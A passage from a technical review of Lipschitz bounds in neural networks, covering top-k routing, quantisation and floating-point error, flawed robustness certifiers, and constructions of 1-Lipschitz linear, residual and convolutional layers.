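where D is the Natarajan dimension, a measure of how many different selection patterns the router can produce. For the linear scores used above, the added cost is no larger in order than the cost of learning the gate.

For other gates, the cost can be unlimited. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with one parameter θ between 0 and 1, inputs x between 0 and 1, and two experts that always return 1 and −1. The first expert's gate weight is

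1/2 + (θ²/4)·sin(x/θ),

which is Lipschitz in θ. If both experts are active, the output is (θ²/2)·sin(x/θ), which varies little when θ is small. With k = 1, the output is the sign of sin(x/θ), which switches between 1 and −1 ever faster as θ approaches zero. This gives infinitely many functions that are all equally far apart. With noisy data, no learning method can guarantee an expected squared error below 1/2, however many examples it has.

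He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, measure how much the gate weights change on average over inputs. Suppose the gate's parameters move by δ, and let ρ be the smallest distance between any two of the vectors wᵢ. The selection changes only for inputs in bands around the walls, with widths of order δ/ρ. Inside the bands the weights can jump by a fixed amount. If the inputs are not concentrated near the walls, the mean squared change is therefore of order δ/ρ. The root-mean-square change is of order √(δ/ρ), which is continuous in δ but not Lipschitz. In their learning bound, top-k routing adds a term of order (Nd/n)·log(1/ρ) to the bound for using all the experts, where d is the number of entries in the input.

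The discontinuity doesn't always slow learning. In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) also count selection patterns, and find that the error in the predicted distribution shrinks like √(log n/n) with or without top-k routing. Using fewer experts at once can make it easier to recover what each expert computes. If Δ is the smallest average difference between two experts' outputs, their error bound for individual experts contains the factor Δ^(−(2N − 2)) when all N experts are active and Δ^(−(2k − 2)) when k are, for k ≥ 2. With N = 8 and k = 2, halving Δ multiplies the first factor by 16,384 and the second by 4. The smaller factor applies only to inputs for which the expert is active, and Nguyen and colleagues have not shown that either exponent is the best possible.

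### Top-k activations and attention

The same jump occurs when a layer keeps only the k largest entries of a vector and sets the rest to zero. If two entries tie at the cut-off with value t, the layer keeps one and sets the other to zero. An arbitrarily small change to the input can switch which one it keeps, and this moves the output by √2·|t| in Euclidean length, which is zero only if t = 0. Sorting the entries without discarding any has Lipschitz constant 1.

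An attention head can apply softmax to only the k highest scores in each row. The jump in its output is then g(v_b − v_a), where g is the attention weight at the cut-off. This is the formula for experts with value vectors in place of expert outputs.

*Mixture of Sparse Attention* (2025) instead selects k tokens from the whole sequence. A small change to one token can push another out of the selection. A later token can also displace an earlier one, so the method needs changes before it can generate text one token at a time.

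## Quantisation and finite-precision arithmetic

Quantisation rounds a network's weights or activations to a small set of values. Rounding the activations makes the output jump as the input changes, so the network has no global Lipschitz bound. However, each rounding error has a limited size, so a weaker bound still holds: the change in output is at most a fixed multiple of the change in input, plus a constant.

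### Uniform rounding

Uniform rounding with step D replaces each number with the nearest multiple of D:

Q(x) = D · round(x/D).

Q jumps halfway between neighbouring multiples of D. With D = 0.1, for example, Q(0.049) = 0 and Q(0.051) = 0.1. The input changes by 0.002 and the output by 0.1, a ratio of 50. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach 0.05 from opposite sides.

Q is constant between jumps, so its derivative is 0 wherever it exists. The Jacobian of a chain of layers with a rounding step anywhere in it is therefore 0 at almost every input. A method that searches for the largest Jacobian norm would report a Lipschitz constant of 0, although the network has no Lipschitz bound.

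A weaker inequality does hold. Rounding moves a number by at most D/2, so going from Q(x) to x, then to y, then to Q(y) gives

|Q(x) − Q(y)| ≤ D/2 + |x − y| + D/2 = |x − y| + D.

For a vector with d entries, rounding moves the vector by at most √d·D/2, so

‖Q(x) − Q(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + √d·D.

No smaller added constant works, because two vectors can lie arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of a jump in every entry.

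Quantisers usually also clip numbers to a fixed range. Clipping never moves two numbers further apart, so the inequality still holds. But clipping can change an out-of-range number by much more than D/2, so the error estimates below assume that the range is wide enough to contain the numbers being quantised.

### How rounding errors grow through a network

Suppose a network rounds the output of every layer. Let Lᵢ be the Lipschitz bound of layer i before rounding, and let eᵢ be the largest possible length of the rounding error after it. The layer multiplies any error in its input by at most Lᵢ, and rounding then adds up to eᵢ. The distance between the rounded and exact outputs after layer i is therefore at most

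Eᵢ = Lᵢ·Eᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ, with E₀ = 0.

For three layers, this gives

E₃ = L₃L₂e₁ + L₃e₂ + e₃.

For example, suppose the three layers have Lipschitz bounds 2, 3 and 2, and D = 0.01. If the first two layers have 100 outputs each and the last has 4, the rounding errors are at most 0.05, 0.05 and 0.01. The total error is at most 6 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.41. The exact network has Lipschitz bound 12, so the rounded outputs for inputs x and y differ by at most 12‖x − y‖ + 0.82.

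The margin certificate needs the same correction. Let m be the margin of the rounded network at x, let L be the exact network's bound, and let E be the total error. An input change δ moves the rounded scores by at most L‖δ‖ + 2E, so the label stays the same if

‖δ‖ < (m/√2 − 2E)/L.

In the example, a margin of 5 gives a certified radius of 0.226, compared with 0.295 without the correction. A margin below 2√2·E, or about 1.16, gives no certified radius.

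Rounding only the weights does not cause jumps, because it gives an ordinary network with slightly different weights, but it can raise the Lipschitz bound. Rounding an n by n matrix with step D can increase its spectral norm by up to nD/2, so a matrix that training held at norm 1 may exceed 1 afterwards, and a valid bound must be computed from the rounded weights.

### Tighter bounds on quantisation error

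The recursion assumes that every layer amplifies the accumulated error by the largest possible factor, but errors can also cancel. If later layers compute 3x − 2x from the same rounded number x, the error in the result is at most D/2, whereas bounding the two terms separately gives 5D/2.

In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) track such cancellation. They write each neuron's possible values as a linear expression in shared unknowns between −1 and 1. The set of values this allows is a zonotope, a symmetric polyhedron. Rounding adds a new unknown for an error of up to half a step, unless every possible input to the neuron rounds to the same value. They apply the method to the original and quantised networks over the same input region and subtract the results.

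Tests on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, compared the method with an existing one from the tool QEBVerif. With extra linear constraints, the method gave error ranges about 70–85% narrower on average than QEBVerif's for the two smallest input regions, but wider for larger ones. Without these constraints, it was nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif's method on average.

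Equilibrium networks apply the same update repeatedly until they reach a fixed point. If the update has a Lipschitz bound r below 1 and each step adds a rounding error of at most e, the recursion gives

e(1 + r + r² + …) = e/(1 − r),

so the error stays limited however many steps the network takes.

Rounding the weights is more dangerous in equilibrium networks because it can stop them from converging. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026) give a simple test in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W, where W is the weight matrix. A positive μ guarantees exactly one fixed point in the networks they study. Changing the weights by ΔW lowers μ by at most ‖ΔW‖, so the guarantee survives if ‖ΔW‖ < μ. The fixed point then moves by at most ‖ΔW‖/(μ − ‖ΔW‖) times its original length.

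Their MNIST network had μ = 0.227. With 8-bit weights, ‖ΔW‖ was 0.035, so the fixed point could move by at most 18% of its length, and the measured shift was much smaller. The network diverged when they rounded its trained weights to 3 or 4 bits, and converged with 5 or more. Training with quantisation restored convergence at 4 bits.

### The straight-through estimator

Quantisation-aware training applies rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. Ordinary gradient descent can't adapt them because the derivative of Q is 0, so no gradient passes through the rounding step. The straight-through estimator solves this by treating the derivative of Q as 1 when computing gradients, while still using Q(x) to compute the output.

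This makes training possible, but the resulting gradients are not the slopes of the deployed network. In the example with D = 0.1, the estimator gives a slope of 1 everywhere, although an input step of 0.002 changed the output by 0.1, which is 50 times as much. Keeping these gradients small during training therefore gives no Lipschitz bound for the deployed network. A guarantee needs both a Lipschitz bound for the unrounded layers and the added constant for rounding.

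Good accuracy after quantisation doesn't guarantee that the decision boundaries have stayed in place. *When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui et al., 2026) studies the smallest change that a person could be advised to make to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Such a change usually leaves the input just across the boundary, with a small margin. On ADULT, an income-prediction dataset, 12.1% of these changes gave a different result after the model was quantised for accuracy alone. Training the quantised model to preserve them lowered this to 6.1% at the same accuracy and number of bits.

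### Finite sets of inputs

Every function on a finite set has a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of distinct inputs. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so even rounding and argmax have Lipschitz constants when computed on one.

The Lipschitz constant is usually too large to be useful. For example, the negative number closest to zero in float32, the standard 32-bit format, is −2⁻¹⁴⁹, so the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero has a Lipschitz constant of 2¹⁴⁹, or about 7 × 10⁴⁴.

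A finite set with wider gaps gives a smaller constant but no better guarantee. If pixel values are multiples of 1/255 from 0 to 1, two different images are at least 1/255 apart. Every classifier of such images then has a Lipschitz bound of 255√2, or about 361, even if it assigns labels at random. The bound only guarantees that the label stays the same within a distance of less than 1/255, where there are no other images.

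The argument for text labels under Levenshtein distance also applies to a language model's prompts. If the vectors representing any two different prompts are at least s apart, the choice of next token, written as a one-hot vector, has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2/s, whatever the model has learned.

### Floating-point rounding in language models

Floating-point formats store a fixed number of significant bits, so the gaps between representable numbers grow with the size of the numbers. With p significant bits, rounding changes a number by at most a fraction u = 2⁻ᵖ of its size, except for extremely small numbers. This fraction is 2⁻²⁴ for float32, 2⁻¹¹ for float16 and 2⁻⁸ for bfloat16, two common 16-bit formats. If fl(x) is the rounded value of x, then

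|fl(x) − fl(y)| ≤ |x − y| + u(|x| + |y|).

The added term is no longer constant, and it has a limit only if the inputs do.

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, in floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this affects language models. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. In one test with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different responses, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens.

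No Lipschitz bound can describe this behaviour, because it requires identical inputs to give identical outputs. Adding a constant to the bound allows the outputs to differ. If both calculations are within E of the exact scores, they are within 2E of each other.

Du and colleagues compared TinyLlama's responses in bfloat16 and float16 and found that they tended to diverge where the margin between the top two scores was small. In the 59 responses that diverged, the median margin at the split was about 10⁻⁵, compared with 5.9 at matched steps in responses that agreed. In 30 of the 59, the top two scores were exactly equal in bfloat16. Such ties occur easily because bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/8 apart. The error accumulated over the model's 22 layers was no larger where the token changed than where it did not.

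These changes can affect whether an answer is correct. With Qwen2.5-3B, changing the format turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 19% of mathematics problems.

Du and colleagues reduced the problem by recomputing the final layer in float32 whenever the margin was below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. This raised the share of identical responses by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of graphics card, but the benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more. Running everything in float32 is slower but more reliable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size, and found almost no variation between them in float32.

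Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, derived a worst-case bound on the rounding error of a whole transformer. The bound depends on the size of the weights and on how fast the token vectors grow as each residual connection adds to them. They also found that when a few entries of a token vector are extremely large, RMSNorm's own rounding error is always small, while LayerNorm's depends on the size of the other entries.

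### When a certificate is wrong

Rounding or programming errors can make a certifier, the program that computes robustness certificates, approve inputs that are not robust. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three such flaws in a certifier published by Leino and colleagues:

- It could underestimate the norms of layers with small weights. The program used power iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from below. To avoid dividing by zero, it added 10⁻⁹ to the length of its vector before each rescaling. When the vector was much shorter than that, the estimate became too small.
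- It certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary.
- With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, rounding made it compute Lipschitz constants of 0.

Tobler and colleagues exploited the first flaw by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST classifier while doubling those of the next. This left the network's true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged but made the certifier's estimate far too small. By that estimate, the network classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly and robustly at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

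They then wrote a new certifier and proved its code correct with Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and uses a method that approaches the spectral norm from above. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, it gave a certified accuracy of 95.40% at radius 0.3, only 0.01 percentage points below the flawed program's figure. However, computing the norms for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

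The proof still assumed that the network itself uses exact arithmetic. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) had already used rounding errors to find an adversarial example inside the certified radius of an unaltered test image. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether the looseness of Lipschitz bounds protects the verified certifier from this problem. For ordinary float32 networks, he found false certificates only for images very close to a decision boundary, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He found none when he searched at the usual radii using test images with 8-bit pixels.

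An attacker who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled its effect in the output layer. Float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the small differences that determine the label largely disappear in rounding. The Lipschitz bound doesn't depend on biases, so it doesn't change. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that received a different label. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates. All the images in these pairs had 8-bit pixels, so restricting the inputs to a finite set would not have prevented the false certificates.

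Murray's solution is a floating-point version of the corrected margin certificate. For a ReLU layer with weight matrix W, bias b and n inputs, the error recursion is approximately

Eᵢ = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)·Eᵢ₋₁ + κ‖|W|‖·rᵢ₋₁ + u‖b‖.

Here rᵢ₋₁ is an upper bound on the norm of the layer's exact input, and κ is about (n + 1)u. The formula uses |W|, the matrix of the weights' absolute values, because rounding errors can add up even when the numbers themselves cancel. The certifier calculates one error bound for the original input and another for all inputs within the radius, then subtracts both from the margin. It also checks that no number can exceed the format's largest value.

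The table shows certified accuracy in per cent for float32 networks. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters. The last column uses tighter error limits, which Murray obtained by also running each network in float64 and measuring its activations.

| Dataset | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
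|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Accounting for rounding error more than halved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but lowered it by less than one percentage point on EMNIST-ByClass with the same network architecture. The results differ because the error bound grows with the norm of the input, which is about 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass.

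The method certified nothing in float16. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, so n·u is 1.5 and the error bound is larger than the values it applies to. In float32, the certifier takes a few milliseconds per input. It computes the CIFAR-10 network's norms in 19.5 seconds by using float64 and accounting for the rounding error. Murray checked the theorems with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program, so it could contain programming errors like those in the earlier certifier.

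## Enforcing bounds in linear and convolutional layers

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which ordinary training does not limit. Methods for limiting it modify the training loss, the weights after each update, the formula that produces the weights, or the optimiser's steps. All of these except loss penalties, which only encourage a bound, can guarantee one. The bound is usually 1 per layer, so that the product rule gives a bound of 1 for the whole network.

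### Penalties in the loss

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero only if the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Every singular value is then 1.

The penalty works well on its own. Brau and colleagues show that, with a suitable step size, each step of gradient descent on it replaces every singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999 over four steps. This update is the Björck–Bowie iteration, a standard way to find the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one.

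In training, however, the penalty competes with the main loss. Suppose a layer has a single weight w, the main loss falls at rate 1 as w grows, and β = 1. The total, −w + (w² − 1)²/2, is lowest at w ≈ 1.19. Twenty such layers have a combined Lipschitz bound of about 33 instead of 1. A certificate must therefore use the layers' norms measured after training.

Wasserstein GANs use a different penalty. A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a second network that scores them, called the critic in this design. The Wasserstein-1 distance between real and generated images is the largest gap in average score that any critic with Lipschitz bound 1 can achieve. Without the bound, a critic could widen the gap simply by multiplying its scores. In 2017, Gulrajani and colleagues proposed the gradient penalty

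λ(‖∇F(x)‖ − 1)²,

where F is the critic and λ sets the strength. Training averages it over random points x on the lines between real and generated images. This acts on the slope of the whole critic, so it avoids the looseness of the product rule. But it only checks the slope at the sampled points, and the critic can be steeper elsewhere, so the penalty gives no bound.

### Clipping and projection

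The first Wasserstein GANs clipped every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. This guarantees a Lipschitz bound because an m by n matrix whose entries are at most c in absolute value has a spectral norm of at most c√(mn).

The bound is usually far above the actual norm. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with c = 0.01, the bound is 10, but the norm reaches 10 only if every entry is ±0.01 and the matrix has rank one, as when all entries equal 0.01. Guaranteeing a norm of at most 1 requires lowering c to 0.001. A matrix with entries of ±0.001 and random signs then shrinks a typical vector about 32-fold.

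Projection changes the weights less than rescaling the whole matrix does. It replaces W with the closest matrix of spectral norm at most 1 by lowering every singular value above 1 to 1 and leaving the rest alone, so diag(4, 0.5) becomes diag(1, 0.5). Computing it requires every singular value above 1 and the corresponding singular vectors. Gouk and colleagues use a rule that takes less computation, dividing the whole matrix by its norm whenever the norm exceeds 1. This turns diag(4, 0.5) into diag(1, 0.125), because it also shrinks singular values that were already within the limit.

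### Spectral normalisation and power iteration

A parametrisation builds the constraint into the network. The optimiser updates an unconstrained matrix θ, but the layer multiplies its input by W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a formula that only produces matrices of norm at most 1. Gradients pass through Φ, so each update takes the constraint into account. After training, one can usually compute Φ(θ) once and store it.

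The simplest choice is spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced for GANs in 2018:

Φ(θ) = θ/‖θ‖.

Dividing a weight matrix θ by its spectral norm, or by anything larger, guarantees a Lipschitz bound of 1. In practice, programs usually estimate the norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector v by θ and θᵀ and rescales it to length 1. Each round turns v towards the direction that θ stretches most, and the estimate of the norm is ‖θv‖.

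The estimate can never be too high, because θ stretches no vector of length 1 to more than ‖θ‖. If the iteration stops early, the estimate is usually too low. For example, θ = diag(2, 1.8) has norm 2. If the iteration starts from v ≈ (0.1, 0.995), which points almost entirely in the weaker direction, the estimate is 1.80 at the start, 1.82 after five rounds and 1.996 after twenty. Dividing θ by 1.82 leaves a matrix with norm 1.10. If 20 layers have this error, certified radii computed with an assumed bound of 1 can be up to 6.9 times as large as the product rule allows.

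One round per training step is often enough. The weights change slowly, so the program can keep v from one step to the next and let it converge over many steps. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) did this for training runs of about 200,000 steps, then used 100 rounds per layer before computing certificates.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with G₀ = θ and repeatedly computes

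Gₖ₊₁ = GₖᵀGₖ.

Each step squares the singular values, so the spectral norm of Gₖ is ‖θ‖ raised to the power 2ᵏ. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm and is easy to compute, which gives

‖θ‖ ≤ ‖Gₖ‖_F^(1/2ᵏ).

For diag(2, 1.8), this bound is 2.69 at the start, then 2.27, 2.09, 2.02 and 2.002 over the next four steps. After k steps, the bound for an n by n matrix is too high by a factor of at most n^(1/2ᵏ⁺¹), which for n = 1,000 is about 1.11 after five steps and 1.003 after ten. Each step multiplies two matrices, which takes more computation than multiplying a matrix by a vector, but the certificates remain valid if the iteration stops early, though they are smaller. Rounding errors can still matter, as in the certifiers described earlier.

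### Gradient attenuation and GroupSort

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian. If every layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1, the gradient can shrink at each layer but never grow. Spectral normalisation sets only the largest singular value to 1, so gradients in other directions may shrink quickly.

ReLU makes this worse because it sets the gradient to zero for every neuron with a negative input. If that removes half of the gradient's squared length at each layer, about a thousandth of the length remains after 20 layers. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights, but one with norm-limited weights can't, so its slopes end up far below the bound and its margins and certified radii are small.

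Limiting the norm of each weight matrix to 1 restricts which functions a ReLU network can represent. For example, an unconstrained network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its first layer maps x to (x, −x) and its last layer adds the two ReLU outputs, so both weight matrices have norm √2. Dividing each by √2 to meet the limit reduces the output to |x|/2. Brau and colleagues note that stacks of norm-limited linear layers and ReLUs cannot represent |x| without shrinking the gradient.

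GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2019, solves the problem by dividing the activations into small groups and sorting each group in descending order. Its Jacobian only reorders the gradient's entries, without discarding any, so the gradient keeps its length. In the example, the first layer gives (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a last layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns exactly |x|.

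GroupSort with groups of two, also called MaxMin, is a common activation in networks with a bound of 1. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proposes an alternative with an N-shaped graph, whose slopes are 1, −1 and 1. According to the paper, networks with a bound of 1 generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it, so extra expressive power could be useful.

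### Orthogonal and almost-orthogonal matrices

GroupSort preserves gradients only between the linear layers. For the linear layers to preserve them too, their weight matrices should be orthogonal, with every singular value equal to 1.

Several formulas produce orthogonal matrices from a free square matrix θ. Two of them start from the skew-symmetric matrix A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley transform is

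Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists, because x·Ax = 0 and so x·(I + A)x = ‖x‖², which is positive for every nonzero x. Transposing swaps the signs of A, which gives

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

since I + A and I − A commute. The matrix exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is its inverse.

Neither the Cayley transform nor the matrix exponential produces every orthogonal matrix. The Cayley transform cannot produce those with eigenvalue −1, as Luo and colleagues point out. The exponential produces all rotations but cannot produce reflections such as diag(1, −1).

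A program can also find the orthogonal matrix closest to θ, which is θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) if θ is invertible. The Björck–Bowie iteration approximates this matrix. According to the *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024), programs often run 3 steps during training and more, such as 15, afterwards. If θ starts with norm at most 1, the norm stays at most 1 even if the iteration stops early, because no step raises a singular value above 1.

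Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid both inverses and iterations. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, multiply θ by a diagonal matrix D:

W = θD, where Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ|)^(−1/2) and G = θᵀθ.

To see that the norm is at most 1, write yᵢ = Dᵢᵢxᵢ. Since 2|yᵢyⱼ| ≤ yᵢ² + yⱼ² and G is symmetric,

‖Wx‖² = Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ ≤ Σᵢ yᵢ² Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ| = Σᵢ xᵢ² = ‖x‖².

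If the columns of θ are orthogonal, G is diagonal and the formula rescales each column to length 1, which makes W exactly orthogonal. Otherwise, W shrinks some directions, and training can reduce this shrinkage by making the columns more nearly orthogonal. Prach and Lampert found that the learned matrices end up close to orthogonal.

The table shows the results of these formulas for the matrix θ with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), which has singular values 1.281 and 0.781. For this matrix, A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and G has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.25). The row sums of G are 1.5 and 1.75, so AOL divides the columns of θ by √1.5 and √1.75.

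| Method | First row of W | Second row of W | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 0.781, 0.390 | 0, 0.781 | 1 and 0.610 |
| AOL | 0.816, 0.378 | 0, 0.756 | 1 and 0.617 |
| Cayley transform | 0.6, −0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 | 1 and 1 |
| Exponential | 0.878, 0.479 | −0.479, 0.878 | 1 and 1 |
| Closest orthogonal matrix | 0.970, 0.243 | −0.243, 0.970 | 1 and 1 |

### Residual layers with a bound of 1

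Meunier and colleagues designed a residual layer, the convex potential layer (CPL), that has a bound of 1 without the weighted average described earlier:

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU or another activation whose slope lies between 0 and 1. The feed-forward layer in Furuya and colleagues' transformer has the same form, with an adjustable step size.

The proof uses the inequality behind LipSDP, Δu·Δv ≥ ‖Δv‖², where Δu and Δv are the changes in the input and output of σ. If the layer's input changes by Δx, then Δu = WΔx. With h = 2/‖W‖², the squared change in the layer's output is

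‖Δx − hWᵀΔv‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 2hΔu·Δv + h²‖WᵀΔv‖²
≤ ‖Δx‖² − 2h‖Δv‖² + h²‖W‖²‖Δv‖².

Since h‖W‖² = 2, the last two terms cancel, and the output changes by at most ‖Δx‖.

This structure also helps with gradient attenuation. For a single input with W = 1 and b = 0, the ReLU version computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which an ordinary stack of norm-limited ReLU layers can't represent. Meunier and colleagues trained CPL networks with up to 1,000 layers without normalisation or gradient clipping. But CPL can still shrink some changes to its input, so the network's true Lipschitz constant may be below 1 and its certificates smaller than necessary.

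Meunier and colleagues derived the layer by treating depth as time. If x moves according to dx/dt = −∇f(x) + Ax, where f is convex and A is skew-symmetric, two trajectories never move further apart. One sufficiently small gradient step on f gives CPL. The simplest step for the rotation Ax is x + Ax, an ordinary residual connection, but its squared length is ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖², so it lengthens x whenever Ax is nonzero. Applying A to the average of the states before and after the step instead gives a Cayley transform, and solving the rotation equation exactly gives the matrix exponential.

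The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), from Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, gives each neuron its own step size:

x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b), where T is diagonal and Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ.

The positive numbers qᵢ are learned. The proof for CPL works for any diagonal T for which T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, and this T meets that condition by the AOL argument. Araujo and colleagues show that spectral normalisation, orthogonal matrices, AOL and CPL all follow from the same condition with different choices of T.

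Small changes to these formulas can break the guarantee. The original SLL code added 10⁻⁶ to qᵢ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In a layer with one neuron and W = 1, this does no harm while q is large, but if q falls to 10⁻⁶, T is half as large as it should be. The layer then becomes x − 4·ReLU(x), which has a slope of −3 for positive x. Araujo and colleagues corrected the formula and retrained their models. The largest model's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the originally reported 27.3% to 20.6% at radius 1, and from 65.8% to 64.8% at radius 36/255.

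*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library of such layers, reports a similar error in the Householder activation. This activation reflects its input across a plane when the input lies on one side of it. The original version lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its Lipschitz constant was √2. Over 20 layers, this multiplies the product-rule bound by 1,024. The library's tests compute Jacobians at random and optimised inputs, which revealed the error.

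### Convolutions

All these formulas apply to the matrix of a whole convolution, which is far too large to handle directly. Reshaping the kernel into a small matrix and making that orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal. Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Theoretically Wrong for Convolutions, but Empirically Effective*, also explain that the exact closest orthogonal matrix isn't a solution because it generally no longer corresponds to a small kernel. Their iteration, which they apply to weight updates, enlarges the kernel at every step and crops it back to its original size.

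#### Working with the kernel

Some methods calculate directly with the k by k kernel. Spectral normalisation and CPL run power iteration by applying the convolution and its transpose to an image. AOL and SLL obtain the entries of G by combining the kernel with itself. The amount of computation this takes doesn't depend on the image size.

Block convolution orthogonal parametrisation (BCOP) uses the Björck–Bowie iteration to make 2k − 1 small matrices orthogonal, then combines them into one kernel whose convolution is orthogonal. AOL and BCOP both produce ordinary kernels, so running the trained network takes no extra computation.

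Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric kernel. The original method applies the skew-symmetric convolution repeatedly to each input and sums the terms of the exponential series, without computing the resulting kernel, so inference is slower as well as training. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) reports that SOC uses 5 terms in training and 12 afterwards. If the skew-symmetric convolution has norm at most 1, the omitted terms have total norm at most 0.01 with 5 terms and less than 10⁻⁸ with 12.

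#### Working in the frequency domain

For a convolution with c channels and wrap-around edges, the Fourier transform gives one c by c matrix per frequency. The transform preserves length when suitably scaled, so the convolution is orthogonal if all these matrices are unitary, the complex equivalent of orthogonal. The Cayley layer uses the Cayley transform to make each matrix unitary, while layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) replaces each matrix with the closest unitary one.

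This requires a lot of computation because an s by s image has s² frequencies, each with its own matrix. With 64 channels and 32 by 32 images, the matrices contain about 4.2 million numbers, while a 3 by 3 kernel has 36,864. The Cayley transform takes roughly 270 million multiplications per layer and training step, compared with about 21 million for AOL's rescaling. Converting the result back would give a kernel as large as the image, so the trained network must keep working in the frequency domain.

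### Steps along the orthogonal matrices

Manifold optimisation keeps W orthogonal without a parametrisation. Training starts from an orthogonal matrix, and the optimiser only takes steps that lead to another one. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W and α is the step size, one such rule is

W_new = W exp(−αS), where S = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2.

S contains the part of the gradient that rotates W, without the part that would stretch it. S is skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal, and its product with W is also orthogonal.

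For example, let W = I, let G have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let α = 0.1. An ordinary gradient step gives the matrix with rows (1, −0.1) and (0, 1), which has norm 1.051. The rule above instead rotates W by 0.05 radians, which keeps its norm at 1. Other rules replace the exponential with a Cayley transform, or take an ordinary gradient step and then move to the closest orthogonal matrix.

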